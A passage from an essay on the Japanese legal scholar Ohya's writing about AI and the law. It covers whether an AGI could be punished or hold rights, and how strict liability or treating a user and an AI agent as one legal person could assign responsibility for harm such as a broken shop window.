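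Vulnerability may matter to more than punishment. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed it among the natural facts that explain why human societies need their basic rules, along with rough equality, limited altruism, scarce resources, and limited understanding and strength of will. Inohara reports that the philosopher Masayoshi Shibata asked what ethics we could share with robots that lack these limits. Shibata answered that people could decide to accept robots that show a minimal understanding of other minds as members of the moral community. An AGI might qualify, but membership wouldn't give a court anything to take away from it as punishment.

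Recent work on switching AI off partly supports Ohya. Alexander and Simon note that prisoners live through their sentences and lose those years. If an AI's state and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are saved before it is suspended, it experiences nothing during the suspension and loses no lifetime. They argue from this that a right to continued existence is compatible with an off-switch. But suspension takes so little from the AI that it can hardly serve the purpose of a prison sentence.

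Other sanctions might work. Arbel and colleagues argue that a competent agent will refrain from an offence if the sanction would, on balance, set back its goals, whether or not it feels anything. For example, a self-driving van that has to finish its deliveries by Friday would be set back if a court kept it off the road until Monday. Taking an AI's money may also work, because without money to pay for computing power it couldn't pursue any goal. Another option is permanent deletion, which Alexander and Simon compare to the death penalty. Ohya himself allows that people could deliberately make an AGI that dies. A robot without a backup would avoid both of his difficulties, but it would be strange to respect a being's rights by making it mortal so that courts can punish it.

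Punishment, then, seems to require something to lose. A finite life is only one example, but an unusually convenient one, because a year in prison hurts nearly everybody, whatever they want from life. A court sentencing an AGI would first have to find out what it wanted.

The sanction also has to reach whoever acted. Ohya's 2021 handout uses the example of Article 199 of the Penal Code, which punishes murder with death, life imprisonment or at least five years in prison. As with the courier and his 300,000 yen, the threat of punishment prevents harm only if the person who hears it is the one who would later be punished. Ohya suggests that law may depend on someone remaining the same person over time. If a company retrains the van's software between the accident and the trial, the court may no longer be able to punish whoever acted.

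In the 2016 handout, Ohya had already considered what could replace retribution if it made no sense for machines. The state could use punishment purely to manage risk, which requires no remorse. He observes that even the death penalty can serve this purpose, as absolute isolation. Some libertarians would abolish punishment and keep only compensation. Ohya also looks at companies, which the law once punished only for other people's acts and now regards as able to commit crimes themselves. Rules for AI based on this model would consist mainly of fines. The model suits instrumental personhood, which the law can take away, as it can from an heirless estate.

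Japanese criminal lawyers disagree about whether such measures would be punishment. In *人工知能の罪* ("The crime of artificial intelligence"), Sato reports the view that deleting the program behind an offence would satisfy society's desire for retribution. Critics reply that a penalty is pointless if the AI doesn't experience it as a burden. Deletion would still remove a danger, but the critics think a measure that expresses no blame shouldn't be called punishment. In the doctoral thesis *AI の刑事責任* ("The criminal liability of AI"), Nezu also asks whether "punishing" robots would change the meaning of the word.

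Ohya's related worry in 2016 was that people often refuse to accept that a company is responsible and go after an individual instead, because they want somebody to bow and apologise. An AGI could pay its fine and still leave them with nobody to be angry at.

### Is the individual the mistake?

Ohya considers an objection to his own argument. Both difficulties are especially acute because modern law starts from separate individuals, and perhaps that starting point is at fault. Communitarians such as the American philosopher Michael Sandel argue that people are born into a society whose values and customs shape who they are. Taken further, this view would make humans parts of a network too, and the terminal in the van would seem less foreign. Ohya adds in a footnote that communitarians seldom go that far, for fear of seeming to ignore individual freedom. Sandel, for example, says that people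 can criticise what they inherit and change what they pass on.

Care ethics, which Ohya traces to Carol Gilligan, starts from the idea that everyone needs other people's care to survive, most obviously at the beginning and end of life. On this view, modern law assumes an independent individual who doesn't exist. Ohya sees a similar shift in Japanese consumer law. It used to treat children and old people as exceptions who needed protection, but scholars and government panels now discuss whether anyone can be led into rash decisions in the wrong online environment. He concludes only that AGI might be an occasion to rethink modern law.

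Of the two replies, communitarianism helps AGI more. It weakens the difficulty about individuality, because if humans aren't self-contained, an AGI needn't be either, but it doesn't settle how to count AGIs when allocating votes. Care ethics seems to make the difficulty about vulnerability worse. If being human means needing care and giving it, a being that was never an infant and doesn't age is further from us than modern law supposed. An AGI depends on engineers and electricity, but so do ordinary machines, so this doesn't show that it needs care in the way humans do.

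The American philosopher David Gunkel objects to deciding how to treat something by testing for traits, because there is no agreed definition of what matters, no sure way to detect it, and no neutral party to decide. He lectured in Tokyo in March 2025 on his book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), which Shimizu (2025) explains to Japanese readers in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a robot a person, a thing or something else?"). Gunkel thinks that in practice we first treat something in a certain way and cite its traits afterwards to justify it. Unlike Sandel, who offers a different account of what human beings are, he denies that ethics should start from any such account. He puts the relationship before the things related. On this view, people could owe something to an AGI even if it were not mortal or even a distinct individual.

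Japanese commentators doubt that the relational view gives much guidance. Inohara expects people who treat robots as companions to clash with people who don't, much as people clash over factory farming, and finds no standard in the view for choosing between the two sides. Shimizu imagines someone who would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger. Gunkel can explain the feeling, but the same person may also believe that the stranger is conscious and the robot isn't, and it is unclear whether the feeling or the belief should decide whom to save. Shimizu therefore suggests that a relationship places special demands only on the person in it, and that these are separate from the universal demands that come with moral status.

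This repair seems sensible, but it means giving up on human rights for AGI. In Ohya's description, everyone must respect a human right unconditionally, including people who have never met its holder. An owner's attachment to her van creates obligations only for her, so the shopkeeper, who has encountered the van only once, would owe it nothing.

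## Assigning responsibility without making AI a legal person

The shopkeeper can get her window repaired as long as somebody pays the 300,000 yen, even if nobody decides whether machines have rights. In a 2016 handout, Ohya considered making a self-learning van a legal person to close the gap in liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen. He also sketched a way to close the gap without deciding what the machine is.

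### Negligence and strict liability

Ohya's 2016 handout treats negligence as a condition that helps decide who must bear damage that has already occurred, whereas most people think of it as a mental failing, such as a courier not paying attention. Ohya adds that cognitive science has cast doubt on the idea that people perceive, judge and then act. If he is right, a law that required finding the judgement behind every act would be hard to apply to humans as well as to AI.

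Some statutes impose strict liability, meaning that victims don't have to show that anyone was at fault. Ohya's example is Japan's law on compensation for nuclear damage. He suggests that attributing responsibility to AI could likewise be just a condition for sharing losses.

Attributing responsibility "to AI" doesn't require making the AI a defendant, because a court can judge the AI's conduct and make someone else pay. For example, it could find that a self-driving van drove worse than a competent driver would have, and order the van's owner or maker to pay.

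Strict liability also makes the lack of foresight less of a problem. A manufacturer with 10,000 vans on the road can predict that some of them will cause similar accidents, even though nobody could have predicted that this van would reverse into this window. If there are 20 such accidents a year and each costs 300,000 yen, the total is 6 million yen, or 600 yen per van, which the manufacturer can add to the price. The law also still encourages prevention. A software update that halved these accidents would save 3 million yen a year, so the manufacturer would have a reason to develop it even without knowing which accidents it would prevent.

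If a court tried to get the same result from negligence, by holding that anyone who sells a learning machine should expect it to behave unexpectedly, every accident would be foreseeable and negligence would in effect become strict liability. Japanese scholars are also looking at the other conditions of liability. KAKEN's *Reconsidering the Significance of the "Illegality" Requirement in Tort Law*, the final report of a Ritsumeikan University project, concerns the use of negligence and "illegality" as two separate standards under Article 709 of the Civil Code, with AI in mind.

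Under strict liability, the legislature still has to choose who pays. If the owner pays, people who can't inspect the software bear the cost of its faults. If the maker pays for every accident, it may hold back a van that is safer than a human driver, because it pays nothing for the human driver's accidents. The legislature can make this choice as an ordinary matter of policy, without the van having to own property or appear in court.

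Responsibility is harder to assign in medicine. In *AI and Law*, a short text for Keio University, Ohya imagines an AI that overlooks the shadow of a cancer on an X-ray, and a doctor who fails to notice the mistake. The patient was already ill, and the AI may well find more tumours than the doctor would have found alone. A hospital that was strictly liable for every missed cancer would be paying partly for harm caused by the disease. Liability therefore requires a standard for how good the reading should have been, and negligence already supplies that kind of objective standard. Ohya expects old legal concepts to remain useful in this way, because law has been adapting to new technology since Rome's Twelve Tables, some 2,500 years ago.

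### What lawyers know and the public believes

In 2016, Ohya worried mainly about how this would look to non-lawyers. He borrowed two terms from Buddhism, in which exoteric teaching is open to all and esoteric teaching is for initiates. In the exoteric doctrine of responsibility, an autonomous person makes a free choice and therefore answers for the result. In the esoteric doctrine, familiar to lawyers, responsibility is partly a rule for dividing up losses.

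The two doctrines have coexisted because they usually hold the same person responsible. Ohya mentions the Japanese expressions for taking responsibility, "cutting one's belly" and "lowering one's head". Both acts require a body, which software does not have. When a driverless van breaks a window and someone is still legally required to pay, the difference between the doctrines becomes visible, and people may trust the law less.

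To show why this would matter, Ohya quotes the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha, who holds that the rule of law depends on officials and citizens obeying the law voluntarily. Citizens won't come to respect the law if they find it obscure or foreign, or think it burdens one group to please another. Tamanaha was describing conditions common in developing countries, but Ohya wonders whether AI could bring similar distrust to Japan, along with a new Luddism.

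There is some evidence that people have the attitude Ohya describes. He gives the example of people who seek damages from public officials personally. Makoto Kureha (2022), in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* ("Should robots apologise?"), quotes a manga character who is furious at getting an apology from a program and demands that a human being come out. Sato cites the view that ordinary people would find it outlandish even to ask whether AI should be punished. But people can dislike a machine's apology without losing faith in the courts, and Ohya's handout gives no evidence that one leads to the other. Motorists already pay insurance premiums towards accidents they had no part in, and they don't seem to feel deceived.

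The worry is also a stronger objection to making AI a person than to strict liability. A shopkeeper can easily understand that whoever profits from a van must pay for what it breaks, but it is harder to explain to her that the van is a person only for accounting purposes. She could also still receive an apology where there is no guilty mind. Kureha notes that Microsoft apologised when its chatbot Tay produced hate speech in 2016.

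Keeping the esoteric doctrine secret would be a poor solution, and it would conflict with Ohya's condition that people must be able to understand the rules that guide them. If responsibility is partly a way of sharing losses, lawyers should say so and defend it.

### A human and an AI as one legal person

Spreading the cost of accidents doesn't help anyone make better decisions. By 2018 this concerned Ohya because he thought modern life was becoming too complicated for the law's foresight loop to work well.

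In a 2018 talk, Ohya considers three remedies. Companies can anticipate what people want, as Amazon does with its recommendations, but they answer to their shareholders, and users can't vote them out. Governments can nudge people, for instance by having fast-food restaurants serve salad unless a customer asks for chips, but that works only if the public can judge and replace those who do the nudging. The EU's data protection regulation of 2018 gives people control over their own data but doesn't ensure that they will choose well. Ohya instead proposes strengthening the individual by changing what counts as an individual.

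Ohya's model is Jeeves, the valet to the rich and foolish Bertie Wooster in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories. When a swindler is after a pearl necklace, Jeeves slips the case out of a coat pocket while helping with the coat, without warning Wooster, and explains later. Ohya imagines an electronic Jeeves that is more capable than its user, cares about the user's happiness and is under the user's control. He would count what the two of them decide as the user's own decision.

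He compares this with writing. People have long kept part of their memory in notes, and nobody thinks a decision is less their own because they consulted a diary. AI could support attention as notes support memory. Suppose someone resolves to boycott a company after a scandal and, a year later, picks up one of its products in a convenience store without thinking. An AI could flag the product through augmented reality. The decision to put it back or buy it anyway would still be the shopper's.

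The legal precedent is the household, which modern law once treated as an "individual". Its male head dealt with outsiders, although in the typical post-war Japanese family the wife controlled the budget. If the law could treat a household as one individual, Ohya sees no obstacle to treating a human being and an AI together as one.

Treating an AI as part of somebody's household would avoid several problems with making it a person. A seller would deal with someone who has a bank account and a body, and the AI would not add a voter to the roll. But the precedent is awkward, because Ohya regards the liberation of women from the traditional household as progress. They needed liberating because they had interests that the household's outward unity concealed. The comparison is harmless while AI has no interests of its own. If an AGI ever had interests, it would be in the same position as the household's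 dependants, and the claim to essential personhood would return.

Ohya also has a practical reason for the proposal. Insurers have used standard contracts because it has cost too much to find out what each customer needs. Since customers can only accept or refuse such terms, consumer law treats their agreement as incomplete and protects them. With enough data, an insurer could write a separate contract for every customer. This would resemble the classical idea of two parties agreeing on their own terms, so the rules on standard terms might no longer apply, even though only the insurer would fully understand the contract. Hiroshi Nakagawa, who spoke at the same event, thinks consumers' only answer is to have AI agents too, and Ohya takes up the argument.

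In this arrangement, people change from actors into managers. They check and adjust what their AI does, and Ohya insists that they must have a real opportunity to do so. Jeeves is an odd model for this, because Bertie learns about the necklace only when the matter is over. To meet Ohya's condition, Jeeves would have to speak up beforehand, or Bertie would at least need a chance to tell him not to interfere.

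### Who answers for an agent's purchases?

Jeeves has a reason to be loyal to Bertie, because Bertie can dismiss him and his living depends on Bertie's income. An AI agent, by contrast, normally comes from a company with its own interests. Ohya accepts that most people can't build their own agents and that somebody will have to oversee the ones they use. He argues that this is manageable because users would have to supervise only their own agent's behaviour, they wouldn't face the imbalance of power that exists between an individual and a company or a state, and many of them already manage people at work.

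The reply covers only part of the problem. A user may well have more power than the agent, but must also deal with the company that updates it. Losing one subscriber matters far less to that company than losing Bertie would to Jeeves. Leaving may also be hard. Ohya points out in the same talk that the EU's right to take one's data elsewhere covers the text of an email but not the tags that Gmail adds to it. What an agent has learned about its user seems closer to the tags, so the right may not cover it.

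AI agents can now make purchases for the people who use them. Suppose the shopkeeper tells one to replace her window, and it orders ten panes for 3 million yen. If she and the agent are one legal person, she is liable to the glazier for all ten. This protects the glazier, who couldn't have known she wanted only one, and may even be fair to her if she set no spending limit. But if a faulty update from the agent's supplier caused the order, this rule alone would treat the supplier's mistake as hers. A second rule is therefore needed to make the supplier liable to her for the nine panes she didn't want. Ohya's household analogy provides the rule for outsiders such as the glazier, but not the rule between her and the supplier.

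Knowledge raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent has read an email warning that the glass is defective, and the shopkeeper hasn't. Nakagawa (2025), in *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, reports Chopra and White's view that the law needs a way to attribute knowledge to an AI agent, and then to the person it acts for. If the agent is only a tool, its user automatically knows what it knows, but they doubt that such a complex system is only a tool. In Ohya's unit, the shopkeeper would presumably count as having read the warning. This would stop people from using an agent to avoid inconvenient knowledge, but it would be harsh on someone whose agent reads 400 emails a day and tells them about only three.

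How much a manager can take responsibility for also depends on which decisions she delegates. Ohya told Suzuki that people now face too many decisions and should leave the less important ones to AI so that they can judge the important ones well. A doctor who looks at thousands of X-rays gets tired, so an AI could first remove the images that are clearly normal. He also approves of using AI to allocate nursery places, because the local authority has already fixed the points each family gets and only the calculation remains. In sentencing, he thinks AI may find similar judgments, but a judge should decide because every case has features that no database records.

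The test in these examples is fairly clear. It is whether people have settled the criteria in advance. The X-rays fit it less well than the nursery places, since deciding that an image is "clearly normal" is a medical judgement. If the AI removes an image that shows a cancer, the doctor never sees it and can hardly be called careless. Responsibility would have to move to whoever chose the system and set the confidence threshold for removing an image, and the doctor is a manager only if she had a say in those decisions.

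Managers also need to know the work. In his 2024 paper, Ohya observes that lawyers learn by reviewing simple contracts, having a senior colleague correct their work and moving on to harder ones. He asks whether society can still raise people capable of acting as autonomous individuals if AGI does the simple work. He doesn't connect this with his Jeeves proposal, but it may be the most serious problem for it. Managers who now supervise AI mostly learned their trade without it, and their successors may depend on it as Bertie depends on Jeeves.

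### Governance without personhood

Another way to deal with unreliable human judgement is to stop relying on it. In his 2021 paper on Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a society that merges digital and physical space, Ohya describes people as the weak link between information and things. Cashiers used to enter a guess at each customer's age on the till, and Ohya reports that for about twenty years they almost always recorded him as a man in his forties. Drivers may ignore a detour recommended by their navigation system because the road is unfamiliar. Sensors can replace the cashier's guess, and a self-driving car takes the detour.

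The system still needs human beings, but only as things to measure. An air conditioner that reads body temperature can work without anyone saying what they want, and people can't choose whether to get goose pimples. This is what Ohya means by governance without personhood. The paper is about a society that could run smoothly without treating humans as persons, rather than about legal personality for AI.

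Such a society might have little need for liability rules, because if every van brakes in time, no windows break and there are no losses to share. Ohya takes the benefits seriously, including less traffic and lower energy use. He has high blood pressure, and admits that a vending machine that refused to sell him salty soup might prolong his life.

Ohya objects that the system leaves no room for justified disobedience. In one example, a poor mother buys one bowl of noodles and tells her child that she isn't hungry, and a smart speaker corrects her. In another, he considers crossings in China where cameras identify jaywalkers and display their names and faces on a screen. He asks what would happen to a pedestrian who has just crossed and turns back to help an old person who has fallen. A police officer would let it pass, but an automatic system can't unless its designers anticipated the case.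 The fines are reportedly only a few hundred yen, because a system that catches everyone can keep penalties light. Ohya expects procedural safeguards to become lighter too, so the helpful pedestrian may have nobody to complain to.

Strict liability also applies regardless of what anyone was thinking, but it leaves people free to act and makes them pay for the damage afterward. A courier could still drive into the shop window to avoid a child, and somebody would have to pay for the glass.

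### The current research project

Ohya's current project, which runs until March 2028, returns to responsibility for decisions made with AI. KAKEN's *Development of AI Technology and Transformation of Person* (2024) starts from the premise that people can no longer make meaningful decisions without help from AI, which raises the question of who might be manipulating them and who is responsible for the results. Ohya thinks that a model in which responsibility rests on self-determination can't settle who is responsible. He plans to develop one model in which people organise collectively to resist manipulation, and another that treats the individual and the AI as a unit, as he proposed in 2018. The NII database lists papers from the project on trust and explanation, the future of consumer law and whether ownership is necessary, as well as the 2024 paper on AGI.

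The collective model could give subscribers the influence over suppliers that they lack under the Jeeves proposal. One subscriber can't make a supplier change its agent, but an association of 100,000 might. It could test updates before its members install them, negotiate the terms and sue when something goes wrong. The shopkeeper would still owe the glazier for ten panes, but the association could help her recover the cost of nine of them from the supplier. The association would probably need to be a juridical person, of a kind that Japanese law already provides for.
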